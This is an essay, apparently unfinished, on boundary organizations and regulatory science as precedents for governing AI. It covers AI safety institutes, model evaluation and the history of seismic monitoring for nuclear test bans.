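# Boundary organizations and regulatory science as precedents for technical AI governance

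## What boundary organizations and regulatory science are

Regulatory science is research and assessment done to answer a regulator's question, under the regulator's deadlines and standards of proof. A boundary organization works between science and politics and is accountable to both. Both are responses to the same problem: officials have to act on technical questions they cannot judge themselves, and the experts who can judge them have interests of their own.

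An official who must set a limit for an air pollutant cannot repeat the toxicology studies herself. The people who could may work for carmakers, depend on grants from her own agency, or have built their careers on one answer, so she may distrust their findings. Such distrust is worse between countries. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) describes how participants in the United Nations talks on the ozone layer presumed that scientific findings reflected the political interests of the country that produced them. A negotiator who accepted such findings then had to persuade her own citizens that she had not betrayed them.

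Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, faced this problem with AI in November 2026, when he warned MPs that the technology was near a "tipping point" and called for international safeguards. One commentator quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* attributed his new concern to a cyberattack on a government department and a letter from officials at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government. The institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham also spoke to Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, who know far more about AI than he does but lead companies that his safeguards would constrain.

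### How regulatory science differs from academic research

Academic researchers usually choose questions that are unanswered and that they have a way to study. Regulatory scientists get their questions from a statute or an official, and may be asked something no discipline would have chosen to study. For example, a toxicologist might spend a career studying how a solvent damages the liver, while a regulator wants to know what concentration to allow in drinking water. That depends on how the solvent causes harm, but also on how much water people drink and how sick some of them already are.

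The deadline also comes from outside. A journal article can still be published a year late, but a late answer to a regulator may be worthless or even harmful. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill that two members of the US Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced in November 2026. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to certain powerful AI models before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible extension of another 30. If the government didn't finish in time, the developer could go ahead, so taking 90 days to reach a sound conclusion would have the same effect as approving the model.

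Regulators sometimes act on weaker evidence than academic researchers would accept, which people often mistake for laxity. Academic conventions guard mainly against reporting an effect that isn't there, and a researcher with weak evidence can suspend judgment. A regulator can't, because leaving a product on the market is also a decision. The law therefore sets how much evidence is enough, and sometimes it favors caution. The US Clean Air Act, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set its health-based air quality limits with an "adequate margin of safety". In other respects, regulators ask for more than a journal would. Academic authors write mostly for people who already know the methods, but the readers of a regulatory study include officials, lawyers for the firm that stands to lose, and possibly a judge. Its authors therefore need to document who handled a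 sample, which protocol they followed and why they left anything out.

These are differences of degree, and the same scientist may do both kinds of work in one week. But a person can be excellent at one and poor at the other, which matters when a government is hiring.

### Boundary work, boundary objects and boundary organizations

In 1983, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn gave the name "boundary work" to the arguments scientists use to distinguish their work from what they regard as non-science. On this view, no fixed list of methods or traits separates the two. Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, attributes the line to "contingent circumstances and strategic behavior", and notes that scholars first used the idea to explain how scientists defend their authority against fraud and pseudo-science, and later applied it to regulation.

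Suppose a patient who has had a seizure asks his neurologist whether he may drive. She tells him how likely he is to have another seizure within the year and says the rest is up to the licensing authority. She has drawn a line between a medical question and a public one. She could have drawn it elsewhere by telling him that he was unfit to drive, and where she draws it affects who takes the blame if he crashes.

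Guston reports that some blurring of the line between science and politics can produce better policy than strict separation, a finding from research on scientific advice to regulators, chiefly Sheila Jasanoff's. He also warns that each side may start copying the other's habits without noticing. Scientists might bargain over a risk estimate, for example, or politicians might present a choice about values as a calculation. In 2000, Guston and his colleagues admitted that nobody could say how much blurring helps and how much does damage.

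A boundary object makes it easier for groups on different sides of a boundary, such as scientists and politicians, to deal with each other. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term in 1989, in a study of a zoology museum at Berkeley where professional scientists, amateur collectors and trappers all dealt with the same specimens for different reasons. Guston and colleagues use a more familiar example, the patent. A scientist can take out a patent to prove that she was first or to make money, while a politician can count patents to see whether public research spending is productive. Neither needs to adopt the other's purpose. However, the arrangement lasts only while both accept it. If politicians stopped accepting patents as a measure of productivity, patents would no longer serve their purpose.

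AI has boundary objects too. In October 2026, Scale published DualChem, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a way of scoring the answers) produced in partnership with the US government's AI testing center. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the aim is to help government agencies determine the risk AI models pose in chemistry. A researcher with no regulatory purpose could use the same scores to compare two models.

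A boundary organization is a permanent institution for this kind of exchange. People from both sides take part in it, and it is accountable to each side separately. The US agricultural extension service is one example. A farmer with a failing crop can ask a local extension agent for help, and the agent can consult university researchers and return with advice that works on a farm. Similarly, the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the car industry fund jointly, supports and reviews research on air pollution that bears on regulation.

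The idea that boundary organizations improve the flow of usable knowledge was a hypothesis when Guston and colleagues wrote about them. Their workshop looked at five candidates, including the extension service and the Health Effects Institute, and they called the exercise a plausibility probe rather than a test. Five cases picked because they seemed to fit can show that the concept describes something real, but not how often such organizations fail or whether an ordinary government laboratory would have done as well.

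Three words help in judging any particular body, and they come from work by David Cash and colleagues, who call the second of them "salience":

- Credibility is whether experts judge its technical work sound.
- Relevance is whether the work answers a question that decision-makers have, in time for them to use it.
- Legitimacy is whether those affected regard the process as fair to their interests.

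### Technical AI governance and the bodies that do it

Technical AI governance is technical work that supports rules and decisions about AI. Much of it is evaluation, in which testers give a model tasks and examine what it does, for example to find out whether it could help someone build a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers often give testers a version with its safeguards weakened or removed. With the safeguards in place, testers might learn only what the model refuses to do, not what it can do. Other parts of the field are monitoring, which tracks systems and their use over time, and verification, which uses methods that the other parties accept to check whether a party is keeping a rule or agreement.

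Methods for evaluating AI are far from settled. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, gave the example of an AI agent (a system that carries out a series of steps on its own) booking a flight. Earlier tests checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight. An agent can pass that check and still have made a serious mistake along the way, which the tester will find only by reading the whole record of its steps.

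Governments began announcing AI safety institutes in November 2023 and assigned them research, testing and guidance. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) calls it unusual for a single government entity to take on all three. At the end of 2026, the main bodies have very different legal positions.

**The UK AI Security Institute** is a comparatively well-funded government research and testing body. The government announced another £120 million for it in October 2026, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It has no regulatory powers. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) stresses that the institute depends on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that it will get access to a model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that anyone will act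 when it and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee's proposed remedy is itself boundary work. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and a new, separate regulator would enforce the result, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Parliament has not yet legislated for these recommendations.

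**The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation** (CAISI), originally the US AI Safety Institute, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by late October 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the center's tasks voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models.

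The center has no statutory basis. A bill to write it into law and give it $20 million a year, double its present budget, cleared the House science committee in June, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that, for now, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to the center. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 doesn't change that. It lets developers voluntarily offer the government early access to a model for up to 30 days, and rules out using the scheme as a form of licensing. The center's place in the hierarchy is also a little unclear. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press in November that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

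**The EU AI Office** is part of the European Commission, which makes it the only body here inside a regulator. The EU's AI Act tasks it with drawing up codes of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes the role of one of its teams, Unit A3, as close to that of a safety institute. The Act as adopted in 2024 also lets the Commission demand information from these developers, evaluate their models and, from August 2026, fine them. British and American testers have no comparable powers to rely on if a developer refuses a request.

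**Private evaluators** have no public authority. The best known is METR, a California research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted outside evaluation, but the companies can limit what evaluators see or stop using them. Gottheimer, the sponsor of the US bill, argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. More funding may solve the capacity problem, but clearances are harder to get from outside government.

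### The precedents

Fields older than AI governance have had decades to work out who should pose the questions, who should fund the research and who should act on the answers. Their arrangements vary considerably, especially in funding, but in every case below the people who measure or advise leave the final decision to someone else.

| Body | Question it was asked | Who pays | Who decides on its findings |
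|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Scientific Experts, Geneva (from 1976) | Could countries detect nuclear tests by pooling their seismic data? | Participating governments | Governments negotiating a test ban |
| International Monitoring System, the global network that watches for nuclear explosions | What have the stations recorded, and could it be a nuclear explosion? | States that have signed the test-ban treaty | Those states, each for itself |
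| Environmental monitoring networks | How much of a pollutant is present, and where does it come from? | Mostly governments | Regulators, or the parties to a treaty |
| National standards institutes | How can different laboratories measure the same thing and agree? | Mostly governments, with some fees | Regulators and industries that adopt the method |
| Scientific advisory committees | Does the evidence support what an agency proposes to do? | Usually the agency that asks | The head of the agency |
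| Statistical agencies | What is happening across a population or an economy? | Governments | Ministers and legislators |
| Health Effects Institute | How does air pollution, especially from vehicles, affect health? | The EPA and the car industry | The EPA, when it sets limits |
| Office of Technology Assessment (closed in 1995) | What might follow from a new technology or a policy towards it? | The US Congress | The US Congress |

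## Judging whether a technical body is both credible and useful

None of these arrangements guarantees that a body's work is sound or that anyone uses it. A legislator deciding whether to fund an AI testing institute would like to know both before something goes wrong. Scholars of science and policy have studied this problem since the early 1970s, mostly for other scholars, and their work contains several tests that an outsider can apply, though some are more reliable than others.

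### Questions that science can pose but can't answer

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg called questions "trans-scientific" if they are about facts and scientists can state them precisely, but no feasible study could answer them. Radiation regulators already knew such questions well.

His main example is whether low doses of radiation cause mutations, at a time when US rules allowed nuclear plants to expose groups of people nearby to an average of 170 millirems a year. Experiments on mice at much higher doses had shown that about 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the natural mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems (about one two-hundredth as much) should raise the rate by half of one percent. Testing this prediction directly, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, would take about 8 billion mice.

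The number is so large because the mutation count varies by chance, by roughly its square root. To distinguish an excess of half a percent from that noise, an experimenter has to find something like 200,000 mutations in the exposed mice and about as many in an unexposed group, and very few mice carry one. Even if the standard is lowered to 60 percent confidence, the experiment needs 195 million mice. Giving the animals about 30 times the dose, roughly what a woman might receive over her childbearing years, reduces the number to 10 million, but the experimenter still has to argue that people respond as mice do.

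So the regulator has to assume something about low doses. She can extend a straight line down from the high-dose results or rely on indirect evidence, which in 1972 hinted that low doses did less harm than the line implies. Either assumption gives her a limit that isn't based on observed effects at the doses she is regulating.

Very rare events raise the same difficulty. Engineers in Weinberg's day might combine the known failure rates of components to estimate a one in 10 million chance of a catastrophic accident per reactor per year. Testing that estimate directly would have meant running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, and nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor might fail. AI testers have a milder version of the problem. If a model never takes some dangerous action in 1,000 runs, they can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about three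 in 1,000. Even a much lower rate could mean many dangerous actions if the model is popular, since people may send it millions of requests a day.

Weinberg also applied the word "trans-scientific" to predictions of what one person will do and to judgments about which research deserves money. No experiment of any size could settle those, so the category is rather loose. His advice to experts is more useful. He thought their most important duty in such a debate is to make clear where the science ends, which they find hard. When John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin fought bitterly with most nuclear scientists over low-level radiation, neither side would quite admit that nobody could resolve the question. Engineers did more than biologists to calm the dispute by building reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of the permitted amount, and regulators began lowering the limit to match.

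### Policy choices presented as findings

Officials who face a question like this have a reason to pretend that science has answered it. *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (Wagner, 1995) argued that US agencies had done so for decades, overstating how much science contributed to limits on toxic substances to avoid answering for the underlying policy choices.

Formaldehyde is one of her examples. Experimenters can count the nasal tumors that high doses cause in mice, but they can't measure what low doses do to people. An agency setting a limit might first decide how much risk to accept, such as harm to no more than one person in a million. Most readers will recognize that as a policy choice. The agency then has to work out what concentration produces that risk, using a curve that extrapolates from mice at high doses to people at low ones. The choice of curve can change the limit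 a great deal, but it may look like just another technical step in the published rule.

*The "Bad Science" Fiction* (2003) describes decisions of this sort as a zigzag between scientific and policy steps. A general disclaimer at the front of a report is therefore nearly useless, because readers need to know which steps are scientific and which are policy.

Wagner thinks the officials behave rationally, since a limit that looks scientific attracts less trouble from politicians and courts. Some don't do it deliberately. But experts then spend years arguing over evidence that can't settle the matter, while the public can't see the choice it might have wanted to contest. By 1987, agencies had issued fewer than 15 percent of the standards that science-based laws called for. Where they could base limits on what pollution-control technology could achieve, they produced on average three times as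 many standards in the same period. Wagner rightly blames the charade for only part of this failure, because toxicology is slow even when everyone is candid.

Even Conrad (2003), a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, called her argument "fundamentally correct in many cases" in *The Reverse Science Charade*.

Weinberg and Wagner both want someone to publicly mark the line between science and policy, but they differ on who should enforce it. Weinberg favored hearings in which opposing experts are cross-examined before a board, because this might force them to admit where their knowledge stops. Wagner proposed a legal duty on agencies to separate science from policy, with courts checking whether they had done so accurately. She distrusts contests between interested parties. *The Perils of Relying on Interested Parties to Evaluate Scientific Quality* (Wagner 2005) warns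 that the parties pick studies apart unproductively and blur the line further, and that the courts and agencies in charge sometimes lack the scientific competence to decide well.

### Whether to fix the line or negotiate it

Under strict separation, scientists do what regulators commonly call "risk assessment", estimating how much harm each level of exposure does, and officials do "risk management", deciding how much harm to accept. The argument for keeping these apart is mainly about accountability. If a toxicologist decides how much risk to accept, voters can't remove her as they could a minister, and they may never learn that she made the choice.

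In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of scientific advisory committees at US regulators, including the EPA, Sheila Jasanoff argued that successful committees negotiate the line between science and policy. When a decision will cost somebody a lot of money, opponents can attack the assumptions behind any study, and experts with better credentials can't end the dispute on scientific grounds. A committee can end it by working out with the agency what evidence is adequate and what conclusions it supports. In doing so, its members settle part of the political conflict, and their scientific standing makes the settlement hard to reopen.

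Jasanoff thought advisory bodies worked best when their proceedings weren't adversarial and their members came from a range of disciplines and understood the agency's problem. She also argued, against Weinberg, that calling a question trans-scientific is itself boundary work, because it lets scientists hand the embarrassing questions to politicians and keep control of everything else. Weinberg's term leaves open who decides which questions are trans-scientific. That decision matters to people with money at stake. Jasanoff observed that industry tended to want scientists to have more influence over regulators, while environmental, labor and consumer groups wanted agencies to hear a wider range of values.

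Much of this disagreement depends on whether anyone can find the line between science and policy before the argument starts. With the 8 billion mice, anyone who accepts the arithmetic can. With formaldehyde, experts may disagree about whether a tumor in a mouse's nose is evidence of risk to people, and also about whether that question is purely scientific. Jasanoff's account fits formaldehyde much better than it fits the mice. But a committee that bargains in private can also easily continue the charade Wagner describes. The obvious remedy is to let the committee negotiate and then require it to publish where it put the line, what it assumed and who objected. Jasanoff's argument doesn't obviously rule this out, and publication would give Wagner a good part of what she wants.

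### Answering to two principals

Guston and colleagues set three conditions for a boundary organization. Both sides must take part, often with professionals mediating between them. The organization must be separately accountable to each side. It must also give people the opportunity, and sometimes an incentive, to create and use boundary objects or "standardized packages". Standardized packages are sturdier than boundary objects and change how both sides work. One example is a model agreement for joint research between government scientists and companies.

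The accountability condition comes from principal-agent theory, which economists use to describe situations where one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to do something the principal can't do. In *Between Politics and Science*, Guston (2000) applied it to politicians who fund research. The scientists know far more about the work than the politicians do, and may want something different from it.

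A principal may hire the wrong agent, a problem called "adverse selection". Guston's example is a patient who knows so little about medicine that he prefers a doctor with an intoxicating, useless elixir to one whose treatment is unpleasant but works. Once hired, the agent may cheat or slack because the principal can't observe her work, which is called "moral hazard". For example, researchers have sometimes spent part of one project's money on another that interests them more. Principals usually respond by monitoring the agent or changing the incentives, and both cost money.

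A boundary organization is an agent with two principals. It has to convince politicians that researchers are working on the problems the public is paying for, and convince researchers that it is helping them with goals of their own. It needs resources from both, so it has a reason not to favor either too much. An agricultural extension agent, for example, works for a state university and has to keep the respect of its scientists. An elected committee in her county also helps set her priorities and can recommend that the university dismiss her. If she tells farmers only what they want to hear, or passes on research that is no use to them, someone with power over her job will notice.

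The arrangement works only if both principals monitor the body and can act on what they see. A ministry can cut the body's budget, but "the scientific community" controls no budget and has no single person to complain on its behalf. Its sanction is usually that good people stop taking part, which may take years. William Clark, one of the workshop's organizers, therefore wanted an outside review to check whether either principal had "stolen the agenda".

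### Why the three qualities pull against each other

Besides knowing who can punish a technical body, we need to know what they will punish it for. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied this in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, using cases from water management, farming, climate forecasting and fishing. They found that a body must meet a threshold for each of credibility, relevance and legitimacy. If it falls below any one of them, it is likely to be ineffective however well it does on the others. The countries in the biodiversity treaty, for example, had little interest in the questions addressed by the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review intended for them, and largely ignored its findings.

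The thresholds are hard to meet because the qualities interfere with each other. When officials help choose the questions, the work becomes more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that the officials also determined the findings. Keeping officials out protects credibility, but the body may then study questions nobody needs answered. Including more of the affected groups makes the process fairer, but may change the study so much that the original decision-maker can't use it. Wheat and maize breeders once kept farmers out of their trials because farmers would have made the experiments harder to standardize. The trials were scientifically credible, but the crops didn't suit local conditions, and farmers didn't like how they tasted or stored.

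Cod fishing off Newfoundland and Labrador shows what happens when a body is close to one audience and far from another. Before the stocks collapsed, government scientists estimated their size partly from the offshore fleet's catches. Inshore fishermen were catching fewer fish and disputed that the stock was healthy, but the assessment had no way to include their observations. The advisory committee was closely tied to the Canadian fisheries department. Cash and colleagues report that such ties generally make managers more inclined to trust the scientists, but can have the opposite effect on people who think the managers are politicized, as the inshore fishermen did. After heavy criticism, the department opened the assessment to more people, and early interviews suggested that this improved the assessment's legitimacy and credibility.

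The committee left out people who had evidence it needed, so fairness and accuracy didn't really conflict in this case. Cash and colleagues call such effects complementarities, which matter to anyone who wants to exclude a group to protect the quality of the science.

When credibility and usefulness really conflict, a body can sometimes reduce the conflict by letting outsiders into one part of the work and not another. In southwest Nebraska, farmers and state officials chose the questions, such as what capping pumping or switching from corn to wheat would do to a shrinking aquifer. Federal and university scientists built the models and kept control of peer review, local technicians supplied well measurements, and the extension agent and the manager of the water district handled negotiations among these groups. In the US National Assessment of Climate Change, regional groups similarly shaped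 the agenda first, and a smaller set of experts did the analysis later.

Cash and colleagues say they have no formula for the right balance, but they think a body that deliberately manages these conflicts is more likely to succeed than one that ignores them. Cash and others reached a similar conclusion in a later article (2003).

### International bodies

Two principals are already hard to satisfy, and an international body may have nearly two hundred. Clark Miller, who contributed a study of the UN climate negotiations to the workshop report by Guston and colleagues, thought a two-sided picture of science and politics was too simple for such cases. Governments differ in how they decide which experts to believe, and so do scientific disciplines.

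Miller studied the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice, which the 1992 climate convention created. Its members, government representatives with relevant expertise, were supposed to give scientific advice to the countries in the treaty, but they rarely did so themselves. They acted more like a legislative subcommittee, asking others for advice, especially the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and then collectively judging the value of that advice.

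Miller called this work "hybrid management" because it deals with things that mix facts and values too thoroughly to separate, such as a national inventory of greenhouse gas emissions. What a country must count is partly a political question, and how to measure it is mostly a technical one. The delegates did this work in four ways. They negotiated standards that combined both kinds of judgment. They exposed assumptions hidden in scientific claims, helped by a consensus rule that let even a single skeptic delay agreement. They decided which institution should handle which part. And they tried to make the result credible to audiences with different ideas of what counts as proof.

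One solution for inventories was to let each country choose its own methods but ask it to compare them openly with default methods that IPCC experts had helped develop. A government could then use numbers its own citizens trusted, and other governments could see where its methods differed from the defaults.

This is a good argument for having an international body at all. A government will find it harder to dismiss a finding as a rival's propaganda if its own delegates helped judge the evidence. Miller also thought boundary theorists had underrated how powerful such a body could be, since it shapes both the research and the decisions. But the more its conclusions affect a negotiation, the more reason governments have to send diplomats and lawyers instead of scientists. This has happened to the biodiversity convention's scientific advisory body, which now works largely as a preparatory meeting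 for the negotiators.

### How good the evidence is

There is little evidence that bodies with these features do better than bodies without them. The Nebraska case can be compared with several Texas water districts that lie over the same aquifer. By the late 1990s, managers in those Texas districts wanted to restrict pumping, but they had few links to the scientists and lacked the information to persuade local people. This suggests that such links help, but Texas landowners also have much stronger private rights to groundwater, which would make restrictions harder to win support for, however many extension agents there were. The comparison also concerns only whether people got models they could use, not whether the aquifer stopped shrinking.

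Credibility, relevance and legitimacy are judgments people make about a body, and those judgments can be wrong. Fishery managers, for example, can trust an assessment that overstates the number of fish. People who have already acted on a report also have a reason to call it credible, so a high rating may be a result of the report's influence rather than its cause.

Guston's measure of success is weaker still, since it requires only that a boundary organization please both principals and stay stable. A body could do that for decades by never telling either of them anything unwelcome. Meeting his conditions for a boundary organization doesn't guarantee even this much. Five years after Congress had closed the Office of Technology Assessment, Guston and colleagues used it to illustrate the logic of stability. The Health Effects Institute was another of their leading examples, though a 1993 review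 had found its research good but lacking in relevance and timeliness. Charles Powers, who helped to found that institute, told the workshop that a boundary organization must care more about competent truth-seeking than about its own survival. By that standard, a body that closes after publishing an accurate and unpopular report may have done its job.

*Toward a general theory of boundary work*, by Clark, Tomich and colleagues (2010), is the nearest thing to a systematic study. They objected that most evidence came from single local or national cases, largely in a few countries of Europe and North America. Studies of those cases associated success with features close to Guston's three conditions. To see how far this held elsewhere, they compared efforts within a research program on farming at the edges of tropical forests, which had ten main sites in places such as the Amazon, the Congo Basin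 and Sumatra.

They found six kinds of boundary work, more than earlier studies had recorded, and concluded that how best to organize it depends on who supplies the knowledge and what users want it for. If researchers are informing only each other, the main task is to keep bad results out. Advising one minister or farmer is a different task, and supporting a negotiation in which each party may have its own experts is another. A body that does well at one may therefore do badly at another. Early in the program, the natural scientists who dominated it mistakenly tried to do the social science themselves, and the mediocre results threatened the whole program's credibility.

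Still, the program had won an award for its science and gave the study institutional support, and Clark and Guston, who co-wrote the study, had helped develop the theory. Comparing successes within one admired program can show several ways to succeed, but it has the same weakness as the workshop's five hand-picked cases. None of these studies started with a list of good and bad bodies and checked whether the criteria distinguished between them, which would be necessary to learn how often bodies with these features fail.

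The tests are better at finding weaknesses than at predicting success. An official who finds that a body answers to only one side or hides its assumptions has learned something worth acting on, but she learns less from finding no such fault.

### A checklist

A new body has no record to examine, so only the first four questions apply to it.

1. Could any study that the body can afford settle the question officials have put to it? If not, its report should admit this where a busy minister will see it.
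2. Pick one of its findings, or the method it plans to use. Can an outsider identify the steps at which someone made a choice that the data didn't settle, and find out who made it?
3. What can each side do to the body if it is unhappy? Look for the power to dismiss its head, cut its funding or stop cooperating. If only one side has any such power, expect the body to lean that way.
4. Who has relevant data or experience but no way to contribute it?
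5. Did its recent reports arrive before the decisions they were meant to inform, and did anyone decide differently because of them?
6. When did it last publish something that its funders disliked, and what did they do about it?
7. Where later events have tested its findings, was it right?

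## Building the science before the rule needs it

The timing of an official's question partly determines whether an affordable study could settle it. In 1958, nobody knew how well seismologists could tell a small underground nuclear explosion from an earthquake. Ten years later they could do it well enough to verify the test ban the United States had wanted in 1963, but the negotiations had already failed. When governments returned to the subject in earnest in 1994, seismologists had a design for a monitoring network and were about to try it worldwide.

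### Geneva, 1958 and 1959

The US government wanted a monitoring system before it promised to stop nuclear testing, while the Soviet government wanted the promise first. In April 1958, President Eisenhower proposed a meeting of technical experts. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) reports that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first dismissed such talks as a delaying tactic. He soon agreed to them, and the Conference of Experts opened in Geneva that July with scientists from eight countries.

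They agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the air and the ocean. Deeply buried explosions were harder, because only seismic waves would reach distant instruments. The experts had data from just one fully contained underground nuclear test, Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT) that the United States set off in Nevada in 1957. Even those data were poor. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how the US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that stations had detected Rainier no more than 250 miles away. After scientists protested, the commission raised the distance to about 2,300 miles because of a recording from Alaska, but the recording showed many other signals of about the same size that day.

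The experts planned to identify explosions by their "first motion". An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the first wave should lift the ground at every station, while an earthquake should make it drop at some. Soviet delegates proposed 100 to 110 control posts and thought existing earthquake stations could monitor underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismographs. He thought this network could identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Both sides accepted his compromise but did not settle who could order an inspection when the instruments were inconclusive.

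The agreement lasted less than five months. In October 1958, the United States set off several more underground explosions, and its seismologists concluded that Penney's network would reach 90 percent only at about 20 kilotons. American physicists also calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. When the experts met again in November 1959, they split along national lines over instruments, theories and data. Barth found, for example, that no Soviet scientist defended the standard American seismograph and no American criticized it.

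They even fitted different formulas to the same explosions. Seismologists measure the size of an event by its magnitude, M, on a scale where each whole step means waves ten times as large. With Y as the yield in kilotons, the two formulas were:

- United States: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet Union: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a 20-kiloton explosion, these give almost the same answer (4.95 and 5.07). For one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. Small earthquakes are so much more common than large ones that this gap of about half a magnitude greatly changed the estimated number of earthquakes larger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans estimated 25,000 a year worldwide, while the Soviets' final estimate was 3,000.

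Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that the Americans had instructions to disagree. Hans Bethe, an American physicist who wanted a test ban, defended the cavity theory alongside Albert Latter, who opposed one. But there was so little data that each delegation could defend an interpretation that suited its government.

Later measurements differed from both sides' estimates. By a formula that Richards and Zavales quote from 1981, a one-kiloton explosion in Nevada has a magnitude of about 3.9, roughly halfway between the two estimates. At the main Soviet test site, the figure is about 4.45, so tests there were easier to detect than even the Soviets had claimed. The comparison is rough because the delegations also disagreed about which magnitude scale to use. The Soviet Union had not yet tested underground, but it had a hint of this from March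 1960, when its engineers exploded 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia, now Kyrgyzstan. The Soviets reported waves as strong as a five-kiloton explosion would produce in Nevada. Latter refused to accept the report without details to confirm it, but it was about right.

### What the money bought

Before the second Geneva meeting, the White House had asked a panel chaired by Lloyd Berkner how to improve seismic detection. In March 1959, the panel recommended increasing the number of seismometers at each station from 10 to 100 and adding unmanned stations in earthquake zones. It also wanted about $18 million a year for seismology, and another $12 million a year for two years for experimental explosions. Until then, pure seismology in the United States had received about $0.7 million a year in national support.

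The government funded the seismology. Most of the work became part of Vela Uniform, the seismic branch of Project Vela, under the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA).

One of Vela's first tasks was to make measurements comparable. Stations had used different instruments, so two readings of the same earthquake might differ because of the equipment, and outsiders rarely saw the stations' paper records. The World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network gave the same equipment to about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States. The US government presented the network as basic seismology, and the Soviet bloc stayed out. The network recorded both nuclear tests and earthquakes, and the earthquake data helped geologists work out how the Earth's plates move.

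Researchers also replaced the first-motion test, which proved very unreliable because background noise often hides the start of a wave. The better method compares an event's body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, with its surface waves, which spread along the outside. When an earthquake and an explosion produce body waves of the same size, the earthquake usually produces much larger surface waves.

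An analyst can first set aside events more than 30 kilometers deep, where nobody can bury a bomb, and those more than 25 kilometers out to sea. In one later study, these two filters eliminated 90 percent of events of magnitude 4.5 or above, and comparing their seismic waves identified the rest.

Some early warnings now looked badly wrong. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, had told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, it was clear that the number was about zero. But the research also produced bad news for supporters of a ban. When the United States exploded a device 350 meters down in New Mexican salt in 1961, the waves were stronger than expected, yet analysts estimated the depth at about 130 kilometers and, in a real investigation, would have called it an earthquake.

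Barth reports that the Defense Department increased government funding for seismology research more than 30-fold in the early 1960s, turning a small academic discipline into a large academic, industrial and military enterprise. Seismologists got instruments and data they could never have afforded, but many of them now depended on one funder. For example, the United States agreed in 1968 to pay for a large array of seismometers in Norway, mainly to study Soviet nuclear tests. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna recount in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that ARPA announced in 1976 that its priorities had changed and it would shrink the array. The staff of NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that ran the array, then worked with American scientists to develop a smaller type that other countries copied.

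Military sponsorship also affected how officials received the findings. In Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, a seismologist there recalls resistance to the claim that seismology could detect nuclear tests, particularly from "exceedingly conservative" people at DARPA, as ARPA had by then been renamed. This is one participant's memory, but an agency that funds most of a field's research can clearly do a lot of damage if it dislikes the findings.

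### The Group of Scientific Experts

American funding improved the science but did not give other governments a monitoring system they could trust. Their seismologists still met only occasionally, at the disarmament conference in Geneva, to present national papers. After one such meeting in July 1973, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two young researchers at Sweden's defense research establishment, concluded that this would never produce anything concrete. Console, who attended the meeting for Italy, explains in *The GSE Story* (2025) that Dahlman and Israelsson wanted a continuous process, with the same experts working to a clear mandate from governments. A standing group could set its members tasks and expect results at the next session.

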